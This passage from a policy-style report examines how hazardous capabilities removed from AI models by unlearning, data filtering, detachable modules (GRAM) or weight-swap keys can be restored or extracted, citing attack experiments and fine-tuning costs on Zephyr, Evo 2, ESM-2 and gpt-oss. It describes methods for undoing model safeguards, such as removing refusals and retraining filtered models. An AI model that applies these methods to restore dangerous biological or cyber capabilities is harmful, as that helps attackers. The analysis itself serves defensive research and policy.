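A third method held up better. Kodama and colleagues trained a student network to imitate the original using only data without the target clause. The resulting pattern was unrelated to the old one, and training on other clauses never restored the erased clause within the 60 rounds allowed. Training on the erased clause itself still restored it every time, as expected, since that amounts to teaching it again.

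Erasure seems to last only when it changes a great deal of the model's internal workings. RMU is popular partly because it edits only a few layers and leaves the rest of the model working well, but editing so little may also be why so much knowledge survives. If so, the unlearning deltas that are most convenient to store and share are also the most likely to suppress knowledge without removing it.

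Full deletion may not be enough either. Barez and colleagues argue that a model could rebuild a removed capability by combining harmless knowledge it still has, for instance by working out a deleted chemical synthesis.

### Comparing a model before and after

Instead of suppressing knowledge, developers can retrain the model from scratch without the unwanted text, which is called exact unlearning. This is expensive, but many regard it as the gold standard because the new model has never seen the text. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) found in *Breaking the Gold Standard* that the text can still leak to someone with access to both the old and new models. Where the old model assigns a much higher probability to the next word than the new one does, the removed text is probably the reason, and an attacker can use these differences to reconstruct it.

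They gave their attack the first half of each removed passage and counted how often it reproduced the second half word for word. On BBC news articles with a small model called Phi-1.5, the rate was 0.4% for the retrained model, 10.1% for the old model, and 22.4% for the two used together. The gain was smaller for Llama 2 (38.4% to 43.8%), which had memorised more of the articles to begin with. On invented patient records, the rate rose from 14% to 21%.

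This complicates the idea that a cleaned model is harmless once the original is public. Releasing the cleaned version made the removed text easier to extract than when only the old model was available. An attacker doesn't need the weights if a company's service reports the probabilities behind its answers. A user who saved those probabilities before the update can compare them with the new ones, and a rule about weight files would not cover this. Wu and colleagues tried two defences. Adding up to ten times as much unrelated text to the retraining made only a slight difference, and adding enough random noise to weaken the attack also ruined the model.

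It is less clear how much this matters for hazardous capabilities. One of the test sets came from WMDP, but it consisted of general biology papers that Li and colleagues had collected as examples of harmless text. An attacker would gain little by extracting sentences from published papers, because they could read the papers directly. The leak would be serious if a developer had trained on secret material, such as unpublished pathogen research, and then retrained without it, because the comparison could expose material that the attacker couldn't get anywhere else.

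### A map to the hazard or a redundant file

These results could support treating an unlearning delta as a guide to recovering hazardous knowledge. Its non-zero entries show which layers the developer edited, and its leading directions respond to the erased subject. Zhong and Raghunathan used those directions to recover much of what unlearning had removed from Zephyr. A cautious regulator might reasonably conclude that nobody should publish an unlearning delta.

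For Zephyr, though, an attacker would have no reason to spend effort on the delta, because the original model is free to download and scores higher on the biosecurity questions (63.7%) than the recovered model did (56.2%).

The point holds more widely, because the directions are useful only to someone who also has a model to apply them to. For anyone with the unlearned model, subtracting the delta is quicker and more complete than using the directions. Someone with only the delta can see which layers changed, but has no activations to compare with the directions.

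There are two exceptions. The first is the leak that Wu and colleagues found, where the attacker wants the removed text and may never have had the weights. The second is that directions learned from a public pair of models might help someone undo the same unlearning method on a different model whose original is secret. Zhong and Raghunathan didn't test this, but it would be unwise to rule it out, since instruction-following deltas sometimes carry over between models with the same architecture.

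The delta is most dangerous when a company serves the unlearned model to the public and reserves the original for approved users such as virologists and security researchers, an arrangement Li and colleagues recommended. If the unlearned weights leaked, the delta would be as sensitive as the original model. Restricting Zephyr's delta would have kept nothing from an attacker, but it would have hindered the outside researchers who used it to find out how much hazardous knowledge remained after unlearning.

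## Models that keep a hazardous capability in a separate module or behind a key

Unlearning a capability produces a delta that can restore it, even if the developer doesn't want one. Two designs from 2026 are meant to produce such a delta, so that approved users can have a capability that the public version of the model lacks. One design puts the capability in a detachable block of weights. In the other, everyone gets all the weights, but only approved users get a short secret key that rearranges some of them to make the capability usable.

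### How GRAM confines a subject to a module

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) presents gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a training method developed at AE Studio with collaborators at Anthropic.

Each layer of a standard language model includes a block of neurons that processes every token. GRAM keeps a large block as the core and places a much smaller module beside it for each sensitive subject. The layer adds their outputs together:

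output = core(x) + m₁ · module₁(x) + m₂ · module₂(x) + …

Each m is 1 when its module is on and 0 when it is off. Switching a module off has the same effect as filling it with zeros, so the module's weights are exactly the delta between the reduced model and the full one. Someone who has the core needs only those weights to restore the capability.

The harder part is concentrating the knowledge in the module. Ordinary training computes a gradient for every weight, meaning the direction and size of the change that would reduce the model's error, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. Gradient routing uses the label on each text to choose which weights to adjust. When GRAM trains on virology papers, the core and the virology module both help predict the next word, but GRAM always updates the module and updates the core only some of the time. On general text, GRAM always updates the core and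 occasionally switches on a random module, so that the core learns to work with or without one.

In the experiments on real scientific papers, the model's core learned from about half of the sensitive batches, although Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives a simpler account, in which the core stays frozen whenever the model reads sensitive text.

### What switching a module off removes

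A model that has never seen a virology paper can still predict many of the words in one, because most of them are ordinary English. Roland and colleagues therefore compare each model with a baseline trained on everything:

compute ratio = (training steps the baseline needed to predict the text as well as this model does) / (training steps in the baseline's whole run)

Suppose the baseline trained for 20,000 steps, and a model with its virology module off predicts virology text as well as the baseline did at step 12,000. Its compute ratio on virology is 12,000/20,000, or 0.6. This doesn't mean the model has 60% of the baseline's virology knowledge, because models mostly learn grammar and common words early in training.

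The first test used about two million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics. Four of the topics had their own modules in a model with 26 million weights. In one prompt, Samuel wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound. The model's continuation had him find a small alien outside when the module for alien stories was on, and see tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

The table gives compute ratios for four methods. "LoRA branches" are low-rank adapters, one per topic, trained on top of a model whose own training covered only the other 44 topics. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted text. For the last column, the team briefly retrained each model on a small sample of the removed topics.

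| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA branches | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

With a topic's GRAM module switched off, the ratio for that topic was 0.77, close to the 0.78 for filtered models, which had never read those topics. Switching off the module therefore worked about as well as leaving the topic out of training. MaxEnt removed less to begin with, and retraining restored nearly all of what it had removed.

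How much of a capability a module contains depends on how often the core learns from sensitive text. The removed topics scored 0.69 when the core never learned from it and 0.89 when it always did, so switching the module off achieved much less in the second case. Better isolation also weakened performance on the topics meant to stay, which scored 0.88 at the first setting and 1.04 at the second. Anyone relying on a developer's assurance that a capability is "in a separate module" would need to know which setting the developer chose.

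### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

A more realistic test used models with 800 million weights. The general training data consisted of 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, code and scientific papers. Another 160 million tokens covered four subjects in equal parts: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised or private code. Each subject's module had 49.2 million weights, which would take about 98 megabytes at 16 bits per weight.

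Roland and colleagues tested GRAM in five configurations, one with every module off and four with a single module on. On average, its results were close to those of five separately filtered models on general text, on the subjects kept and on the subjects removed. GRAM needed one training run, while filtering needed five. With the virology module on, GRAM's compute ratio on virology was about 0.98. A module can also be partly on. As the team raised m from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on), performance on the module's subject rose steadily and general performance stayed flat, so a developer could in principle offer several levels of access from one file.

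The team then tested whether an attacker could restore a removed subject. They retrained each model on about 0.5 million tokens from the subject, roughly 1.3% of what the baseline had seen. GRAM resisted retraining about as well as the filtered models did, while MaxEnt's removal was mostly reversed. This was a small attack, and Roland and colleagues expect one with far more data or computing power to partly succeed even against filtered models, which resist retraining better than unlearned ones do.

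The LoRA branches did about as well as GRAM in this experiment. A developer can therefore get a detachable capability without GRAM, since a filtered model with an adapter trained on the sensitive material has much the same structure. GRAM's modules combined better, though. With all four switched on, virology performance was as good as with the virology module alone, whereas adding several adapters together made every subject worse. Four modules that combine freely give 16 configurations, each of which would need its own training run with filtering.

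### When half the labels are missing

GRAM also removes hazardous subjects more effectively when some of the training data is mislabelled. Developers can't check trillions of tokens by hand, so some hazardous documents will always be labelled as general text. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data for a model with 400 million weights. Filtering and the LoRA branches treated the unlabelled text as general, while GRAM trained on it with every module switched on. The model then scored 0.60 on the removed subjects with GRAM and 0.85 with each of the other two methods. GRAM's score on general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99.

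Earlier work had found the same effect. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the general technique and used it to remove capabilities by deleting a chosen region of a network. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined it by reserving a few attention heads and neurons in every layer for the unwanted subject and setting them to zero after training. Shilov and colleagues suggest that labelled examples make the reserved weights specialise in the subject, so that most of the learning from similar unlabelled text also happens in those weights.

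In their largest experiment, the researchers removed knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. Restoring it took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million for a model whose biology knowledge had been removed with RMU, the method that Li and colleagues used on Zephyr. But the researchers' method slowed general training by 6%, and the removal is permanent unless someone keeps a copy of the deleted weights.

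It is too early to conclude that gradient routing beats filtering in practice, because the missing labels in the GRAM experiment were spread at random. A real classifier probably errs more on particular kinds of document, such as those that describe a hazardous method in unusual terms. Roland and colleagues list this as an open question.

### Results at larger scale

The team also trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, keeping the amount of sensitive data at 1% of the general data. GRAM and the LoRA branches performed similarly to filtering at every size. At larger sizes, models that kept virology but had the other subjects removed fell further behind the baseline on the removed subjects, and retraining restored less of the lost performance.

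Part of the improvement under retraining comes from the design of the test. The attacker always had 0.5 million tokens, which was about a fifth of the baseline's training data on the subject for the smallest model but only about 0.2% for the largest. An attacker who wants to restore the capability in a bigger model would presumably collect more data. The two largest sizes also had only one run each.

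Compute ratios can also mislead here because the baseline improves with model size. In a blog post about the work, Roland and colleagues caution that bigger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A regulator concerned about what a model can do would care about that absolute level. A large model with its virology module off might still be better at virology than a small model with all its modules on.

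All these scores measure how well a model predicts text. Nobody has tested whether a GRAM model with a module switched off is worse at a dangerous task, or whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. Some hazardous knowledge may also overlap so much with ordinary science that no training method could separate the two. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

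### A key that rearranges the weights

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proposes Tiered Language Models, which are meant to let developers publish a complete model while restricting some of its capabilities. The models behave normally when run as downloaded. Authorised users also receive a key, a list of components to swap. Swapping them rearranges the same weights into a second model with extra capabilities.

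Earlier locks used a password that the user typed into the prompt. They are weak because an attacker can train the model to show the locked behaviour without the password, as researchers have done with a small number of examples. El Feghali and colleagues' key acts on the weights instead, so no prompt can supply it.

The components are single neurons and attention heads, the units that relate different parts of a text to one another. Every swap exchanges two of the same kind from different layers. In a toy model with three neurons in each of two layers, a key that swaps b with f would work like this:

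```
             public       with key
layer 1:   [ a  b  c ]   [ a  f  c ]
layer 2:   [ d  e  f ]   [ d  e  b ]
```

No weight changes its value, but b now acts at a different stage of the calculation, which changes the model's output. In the version with 180 million weights, the key swaps 878 pairs of neurons and two pairs of attention heads, which together hold about 5% of the weights. Subtracting one arrangement from the other would give an ordinary restoring delta, but nobody needs to store it, because anyone with the public weights and the list of swaps can produce it.

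A developer can't add a key like this to a finished model. When El Feghali and colleagues swapped about 5% of the weights in an existing model, Qwen-3-8B, its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. So they train the model for both arrangements from the start, in two stages.

In the first stage, the model learns from public text in both arrangements. Training updates the 5% of weights that the key will move using only errors made in the keyed arrangement, and updates the other 95% using errors from both. Since errors in the public arrangement don't change the movable weights, the public model learns to depend mainly on the rest.

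In the second stage, the developer freezes the 95% and trains the movable weights on private data, with the key applied. This training minimises

L = L_private + β · L_drift

L_private is the keyed model's error on the private data. L_drift measures how far the public model's predictions have moved since the end of the first stage, and β sets how heavily to penalise that movement. The penalty is necessary because the two models are different arrangements of the same weights, so training the keyed model on new data could easily disturb the public one.

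Running the keyed arrangement on every twentieth step of the first stage adds only about 5% to the computation required. In a version that ran it on every step, the public model needed roughly 6% more steps than a conventional model to reach the same quality.

The key is also very small. For El Feghali and colleagues' 180-million-weight model, it would take up 5.85 kibibytes, compared with 3 mebibytes for a LoRA adapter that learned Spanish about as well as the model did with its key. For a model with 100 billion weights, they estimate about 266 kibibytes for the key and 1.9 gibibytes for the adapter. These key sizes assume the most compact encoding possible, which the team has not built, and no one has trained a tiered model with anywhere near 100 billion weights.

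### Spanish, instructions and 400 invented people

El Feghali and colleagues tested their design on harmless skills because their models were too small to have hazardous ones. They first trained a 650-million-weight model on 4 billion tokens of Spanish. The model's Spanish improved steadily in the keyed arrangement but not in the public one, and it kept its English in both.

They then trained a model of the same size to follow instructions. On a standard instruction-following test, the win rate rose from about 50% to over 85% in the keyed arrangement and dropped to about 15% in the public one. The team regards 15% as normal for a model without instruction training.

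The last test used 400 invented people, each with an age, profession, hobby and salary. The 180-million-weight model recalled every fact with the key and none without it.

The design also works with several keys. In a three-key version, the first key unlocked German, adding the second unlocked Turkish as well, and adding the third also unlocked Spanish. This would suit an organisation with graded clearances, where senior staff can do everything junior staff can.

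The team tried three attacks, all aimed at the invented biographies. First, they trained the public arrangement on facts about half of the people to see whether facts about the other half would surface. None did, even after 100 passes through the data. Unlearned models failed a similar test by Deeb and Roger, so the key seems to hide facts far better than unlearning does.

In the second attack, the team applied randomly chosen parts of the key. Accuracy stayed near zero until they applied more than 90% of the swaps, and then rose steeply. They conclude that the key behaves "more like a cryptographic secret than a soft access control". But they offer no mathematical proof of security, and they didn't search systematically for the missing swaps.

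The third attack used weight size to find the movable neurons, which tend to have smaller weights than their neighbours after private training. A simple ranking by size identified them with an F1 score of about 0.54, where 1 would be perfect. This narrows the search but doesn't reveal where the neurons go. El Feghali and colleagues accept that a stronger attack could build on this result.

It is unclear how far these results apply to hazardous capabilities. Spanish is easy to tell apart from English, and the invented biographies have no connection with anything else the model knows, but dangerous virology overlaps with ordinary biology. An attacker also couldn't find the biographies anywhere else, whereas someone who wants a model that knows virology could ignore the key and train the public arrangement on published papers. The key therefore looks most useful for information that outsiders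 can't get, such as a company's confidential records or unpublished research.

### Custody, copying and leaks

Both designs control access to a capability by controlling access to a file. Even if a developer vets its users carefully, the restriction fails if one of them shares the file or stores it insecurely. How much damage a leak does, and whether the developer can repair it, depend on where the rest of the model is.

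The safest arrangement is for the developer to run everything on its own servers and switch on the virology module only for approved accounts. Users never receive the module, so they can't copy it, and the developer can withdraw access by closing an account. Thinking Machines similarly argues that when customers fine-tune a model the company hosts, the company can monitor what they do and revoke their access.

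Unauthorised users can still get into a hosted model. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, to selected organisations. A small group got in on the day of the announcement by guessing the model's web address, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group still had access but had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. Because Anthropic controlled the service, it could shut the group out once it knew how they had got in. If the contractor had instead held a capability module for a public model, a single leaked copy would have given the group permanent access to the capability.

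Roland and colleagues also suggest that developers could publish a model's core and withhold its hazardous modules. The withheld modules would then be as sensitive as an unlearning delta whose unlearned model is public. Unless the modules leaked, outsiders would have only the core, which would have learned relatively little about the hazardous subject, and they would need material from elsewhere to rebuild the missing capability.

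Someone seeking the missing virology knowledge might not need to retrain the core, since they could put that knowledge in the prompt. One reply on the forum LessWrong, where Roland and colleagues announced GRAM, noted that a developer running the model could notice such a prompt and intervene. Once the core is published, others can run it themselves, and the developer can't see their prompts or intervene.

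Publishing a tiered model and guarding its key is riskier, because everyone who downloads the model already has the restricted knowledge in scrambled form. If the key leaks, it opens every copy, including those downloaded years earlier. The developer can't issue a new key for those copies, because the swaps are fixed during training. Everyone cleared for a given tier also has to hold the same key, so a leaked key wouldn't show who leaked it. Even if the key never leaks, the lock has to withstand every attack anyone invents while the knowledge remains dangerous.

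El Feghali and colleagues argue that withholding adapters defeats the purpose of open release, because outside researchers can't study the missing weights. Publishing everything lets researchers examine all the weights, but without the key they can't run the restricted model, which is the part that most needs checking. A more convincing benefit of the design is that a hospital or law firm with the key could run the full model on its own computers without sending private data to a developer. This is a good reason to use keys for commercial features or licensed data, where a leak would be expensive but survivable. For knowledge that could help someone cause a pandemic, withholding the module seems clearly better.

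A key also makes a published model harder to inspect. Safety tests on the public arrangement of the weights would miss the hazardous capability, so a reviewer would need to know that a key existed and be able to use it. A dishonest developer could choose not to disclose the key. The closest earlier method that El Feghali and colleagues cite is TrojanNet, published in 2020, which hides a secret network inside a harmless one by rearranging its weights.

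A key also doesn't look dangerous when someone uploads it. McGill-NLP's page for *TLM-70M*, one of its small models, offers the weights for download along with what the group calls the secret key. This does no harm, since the model was trained only on ordinary web text, but it shows that a key is just a short list of positions to swap. Applying the key once opens the restricted arrangement, and applying it again closes it. The same file therefore restores capabilities and locks them away, so a rule written only for files that restore capabilities would cover both uses. Export law already has a category for tokens that activate dormant encryption, which may fit such a key better than any rule about model weights.

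## What it costs an outsider to rebuild a removed capability

If outsiders can train their own restoring delta in a weekend for a few hundred dollars, keeping a module, key or unlearning delta secret offers very little protection. The cost depends on the training data, computing time and skill required, and on how much of the capability the delta restores.

A capability that a developer removed after training is usually cheap to restore. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a few hundred steps of fine-tuning restored such a capability at negligible cost. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of text. Restoring the capability should cost more if the developer filtered the subject out of the pretraining data, because the model never learned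 it.

### Ten thousand steps against a filtered model

O'Brien and colleagues trained their 6.9-billion-weight models on 550 billion tokens and measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP's biosecurity questions. Those questions are easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%, close to the unfiltered model's score of about 50%. The researchers therefore used two harder versions. One kept only the 868 questions that other models couldn't guess from the answer options alone. The other required the model to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, and on this version the filtered models did no better than chance.

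The team then fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the removed subject, around 600 times as much as Roland and colleagues used to retrain GRAM. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't change the filtered models' scores, but it quickly made circuit breaking ineffective. A company that adapts a filtered model is therefore less likely to restore the missing knowledge by accident than one that adapts an unlearned model.

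Still, 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the data the models were originally trained on. O'Brien and colleagues report that the attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 AI chips. Maiwald and colleagues read this as the total for four runs and estimate that one run cost about $50. If each run took 17 hours, it would cost $170, which would also be little obstacle.

The two papers also describe the 10,000-step endpoint differently. O'Brien and colleagues present it as the length of attack that the filter withstood, while Maiwald and colleagues treat it as the most an attacker needs to recover the lost performance. The distinction may not matter much in practice, because O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run a few thousand more at very little extra cost.

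A durability figure is only as reliable as the attacks used to measure it. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, by Qi, Wei and colleagues, warns that such tests can easily make a safeguard look stronger than it is. O'Brien and colleagues cite that paper as one reason for leaving TAR, a rival method, out of the comparison. TAR was designed to resist tampering, but later tests found that it struggled against fine-tuning and made models less fluent.

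O'Brien and colleagues say that their attacks set only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. They tested fairly weak models with no instruction training, and measured knowledge of facts rather than the ability to carry out a dangerous task. When they combined fine-tuning with a passage containing the answer, every defence they tried failed.

### The price of the training material

Someone attacking a filtered language model may spend far more on suitable text than on computing time. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing research collection of 24,453 documents. Because Li and colleagues spent over $200,000 on the WMDP datasets and questions, O'Brien's team suggests an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help to obtain such text.

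This estimate could be too high or too low. Part of the $200,000 paid experts to write thousands of exam questions, which an attacker doesn't need, but truly dangerous material would be harder to find and judge than WMDP's proxies. Nobody knows how much the effort put into collecting material affects what a model learns from it. O'Brien and colleagues released their unfiltered models but, as a precaution, withheld the documents their filter had caught, which they seem to have considered more sensitive.

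### Viruses missing from a genome model

In biology, much of the relevant data is already public. Evo 2, a model trained on DNA instead of human language, is a good example. Arc Institute and its partners released it in February 2025, when it was the largest fully open biological AI model, according to the institute's *Evo 2*. Researchers use it to predict the effects of genetic changes and to generate new sequences. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as plants and animals) from the training data so that the open model wouldn't help anyone design dangerous human viruses.

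Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, tested whether fine-tuning could undo this exclusion. They trained the version with 7 billion weights on the genomes of 110 human-infecting viruses, using four H100 chips. As a control, they trained another copy on viruses that infect only bacteria.

Black and colleagues first measured perplexity, where lower is better, on 12 viral genomes that they had held back from training. It fell from 3.83 to 3.55 in the copy trained on human viruses and to 3.73 in the control, which was trained further without them. About a third of the improvement came without any human viruses, and the remaining gap between the two copies was not statistically significant. They had shortened the sequences the model could process from a million units to 4,096, which they suspect damaged it, and any further training might have repaired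 some of the damage.

The second test gives better evidence that a hazardous ability returned. The models had to pick out mutations that help SARS-CoV-2 escape antibodies, although none of them had trained on that virus. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model ranks a random escape mutation above a random ordinary one, so guessing scores 0.5. The original Evo 2 and the control did no better than guessing. The copy trained on human viruses scored 0.59, well below a specialised tool's 0.8.

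It is hard to say what share of the lost ability this represents because, as Maiwald and colleagues point out, nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter. The filter may also have removed less than its designers hoped. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes tests on the same 7-billion-weight model. Its abstract on the Scale Labs site reports that fine-tuning rapidly recovered excluded knowledge in some cases, and that a simple classifier could find signs of hazardous knowledge in the activations of models that had not been fine-tuned.

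Black and colleagues redacted parts of their methods and did not publish their code, though they offer it to others on reasonable request.

### Protein models with an unfiltered twin

Maiwald and colleagues, many of them at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), trained filtered and unfiltered versions of the same models, which provided the missing comparison. The models used the ESM-2 design, which learns from protein sequences by filling in hidden parts, and came in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights.

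Filtering out viral proteins worked, at least for the larger models. At 3 billion weights, it lowered the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins by 0.124, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Performance on other proteins hardly changed. But fine-tuning on the removed proteins brought average performance back to the unfiltered level at every size. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on a single H100 and cost $47 to $79. The restored models became slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but this loss was much smaller than their gain on viral ones.

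Restoration costs more in bigger models. At the same prices, it would cost a little over $1 for the model with 150 million weights and about $15 for the one with 650 million. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. If it kept rising in proportion to size, restoring a model with 100 billion weights would cost roughly $1,600 to $2,600. If it rose with the square of size, the cost would be $52,000 to $88,000. Both estimates extrapolate far beyond the results from one family of protein models. The trend also may not hold for language models. The share of the original training tokens needed for recovery grew with size in the protein models, but Rathi and Radford did not find this in their language models.

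The dollar figures exclude the work of finding and preparing the sequences, most of which are public. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to such data, since their models needed examples from a virus family to perform well on it. But one of their experiments weakens the case for this. After they fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory results for only non-viral proteins, it closed 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model in predicting viral mutations on one benchmark and 33% on another. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so it stayed ahead.

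None of these scores measures the ability to cause harm, but they weaken a common argument for open release. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing their weights. Maiwald and colleagues withheld their own weights, data and fine-tuning code.

### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

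A developer can also try to estimate an attacker's best result before releasing a model. OpenAI did this in 2025 with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two new open-weight models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who has strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but can't afford to build such a model from scratch.

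The researchers rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which nearly eliminated refusals. They also used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning tools to train versions to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. For comparison, they tested OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

On OpenAI's own biology tests, the tuned model beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the rest. It was also worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols. On further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the model did about as well as o3 on average and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. The version tuned for hacking improved slightly on professional-level contest problems, but within the margin of error. No model completed any of the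 simulated network attacks without hints.

Most of the biology gains came from removing refusals and from the browsing tool, so even a delta from a million-dollar training effort may contain little new biological knowledge. The original model had never refused the hacking test problems. It failed them mostly for general reasons, such as poor time management, which extra training on hacking did little to fix.

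The experiment provides less evidence about restoring filtered knowledge. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology-related datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which has similar general ability but did not have its biology data cut in this way. Using less biology data is evidently much weaker than the strict filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. The most important attack on a filtered model is further pre-training on the filtered documents, which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge might have produced larger gains than their method did.

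Tests of maliciously fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss helped OpenAI decide to release the model. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group concluded that these versions did not reach the company's "High" level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI also judged the marginal risk to be small, because on most biology tests another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. The other models had not undergone the same malicious fine-tuning, so their worst case may be worse than the comparison suggests. OpenAI did not release the tuned weights and described the training only in general terms.

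### Tests of newer open-weight models

Thinking Machines ran a similar but apparently narrower test on Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026. It trained versions of the models to comply with harmful requests and found that they gave no help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber tasks beyond what existing open-weight models already gave. In its account of the test, the company gives no scores and doesn't mention the extra training in biology and hacking that OpenAI attempted. The result is therefore better evidence of what the models already knew than of what an attacker could add.

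Meta did not try malicious fine-tuning before releasing Code World Model, a programming model with 32 billion weights. Its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) assumes that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. This assumption is weak for a public model, because one expert can upload a delta that thousands of others can use. Meta compared the model with three other open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b, and found it no more dangerous. But Meta acknowledges that safety training may have lowered some models' scores on the hacking tests, and it plans to include malicious fine-tuning in future.

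### The costs side by side

The table covers the experiments that give some idea of an attacker's costs.

| Experiment | Data | Compute | Expertise | Capability regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered language model, 6.9 billion weights (O'Brien and colleagues) | 305 million tokens from an existing specialist collection | About $50 to $170 | Ordinary fine-tuning skills | At most, the test performance lost to filtering |
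| ESM-2, 3 billion weights (Maiwald and colleagues) | Public viral protein sequences | $47 to $79 | Experience with protein models | All of the average loss |
| Evo 2, 7 billion weights (Black and colleagues) | 110 viral genomes | Four H100 chips | Experience with genome models | Partial: AUROC of 0.59, against 0.8 for a specialised tool |
| gpt-oss-120b (Wallace and colleagues) | Public and private specialist datasets | Assumed budget of at least $1 million | A leading AI company's staff and tools | Refusals removed; biology close to o3; little gain in hacking |

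The prices in the first two rows cover one successful run. An attacker would also pay for failed attempts and for testing the result, which may be difficult for someone who doesn't already know the subject.

The expertise an outsider needs is the hardest of these requirements to quantify, and it is probably falling. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* lists help with removing safeguards from open biological models as one way language models add to biological risk. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test AISI built of whether coding agents can recreate biological tools from limited public information. AISI expects agents to get better at this. If they do, withholding a delta while publishing a detailed account of how to train it will offer less and less protection.

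### When withholding a delta buys time

If an unlearned model's weights are public, withholding the restoring delta delays an outsider by almost no time. For a small filtered protein model, the delay is perhaps a day of computing plus the time needed to gather public data. Withholding the delta still has some value, since many people who would download a finished file would never train one. GovAI similarly describes filtering as slowing or deterring attackers without blocking them. But a safeguard that mainly deters unskilled people is of limited use against those most able to misuse a specialised biological model.

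Withholding a delta delays outsiders much longer when they can't get the training material, as when a laboratory fine-tunes a model on its own unpublished pathogen research. The delay would last until the research leaked, someone repeated it or a model could derive the findings without it. The laboratory would have to guard the data as carefully as the delta, because an outsider with the data could train a new delta for any suitable open model.

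A delta can also be hard to reproduce because few people have the money and skill to train it, as with OpenAI's tuned versions of gpt-oss. Withholding the delta then gives protection only until training costs fall or a better open-weight model appears. The newer model might match the tuned one without special training, which would make the withheld file useless to an attacker.

How much the delay helps depends on what defenders do with it. In cybersecurity, a few months could be enough to find and patch many of the flaws that a restored model would exploit. Vaccines and disease surveillance generally take longer to build, so a delay of the same length would probably help less against a biological threat.

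## The H5N1 papers and the oversight of dual-use research

The researchers who restored filtered abilities to protein and genome models seem to have decided for themselves what to withhold. Biologists have argued for much longer about who should make such decisions, because a lot of pathogen work is dual-use research, meaning it has a legitimate purpose but its results could also help someone do harm. The best-known dispute, in 2011 and 2012, concerned two papers on bird flu. Their sensitive content closely resembled a weight delta, because it was a short list of changes to a known virus. Other laboratories already had the starting virus and would need the list to make a more dangerous one.

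### Advice to redact, and its reversal

The papers were about H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but often kills those it does. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had submitted one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin the other to *Nature*. Each described a modified virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble those of humans. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had paid for both studies.

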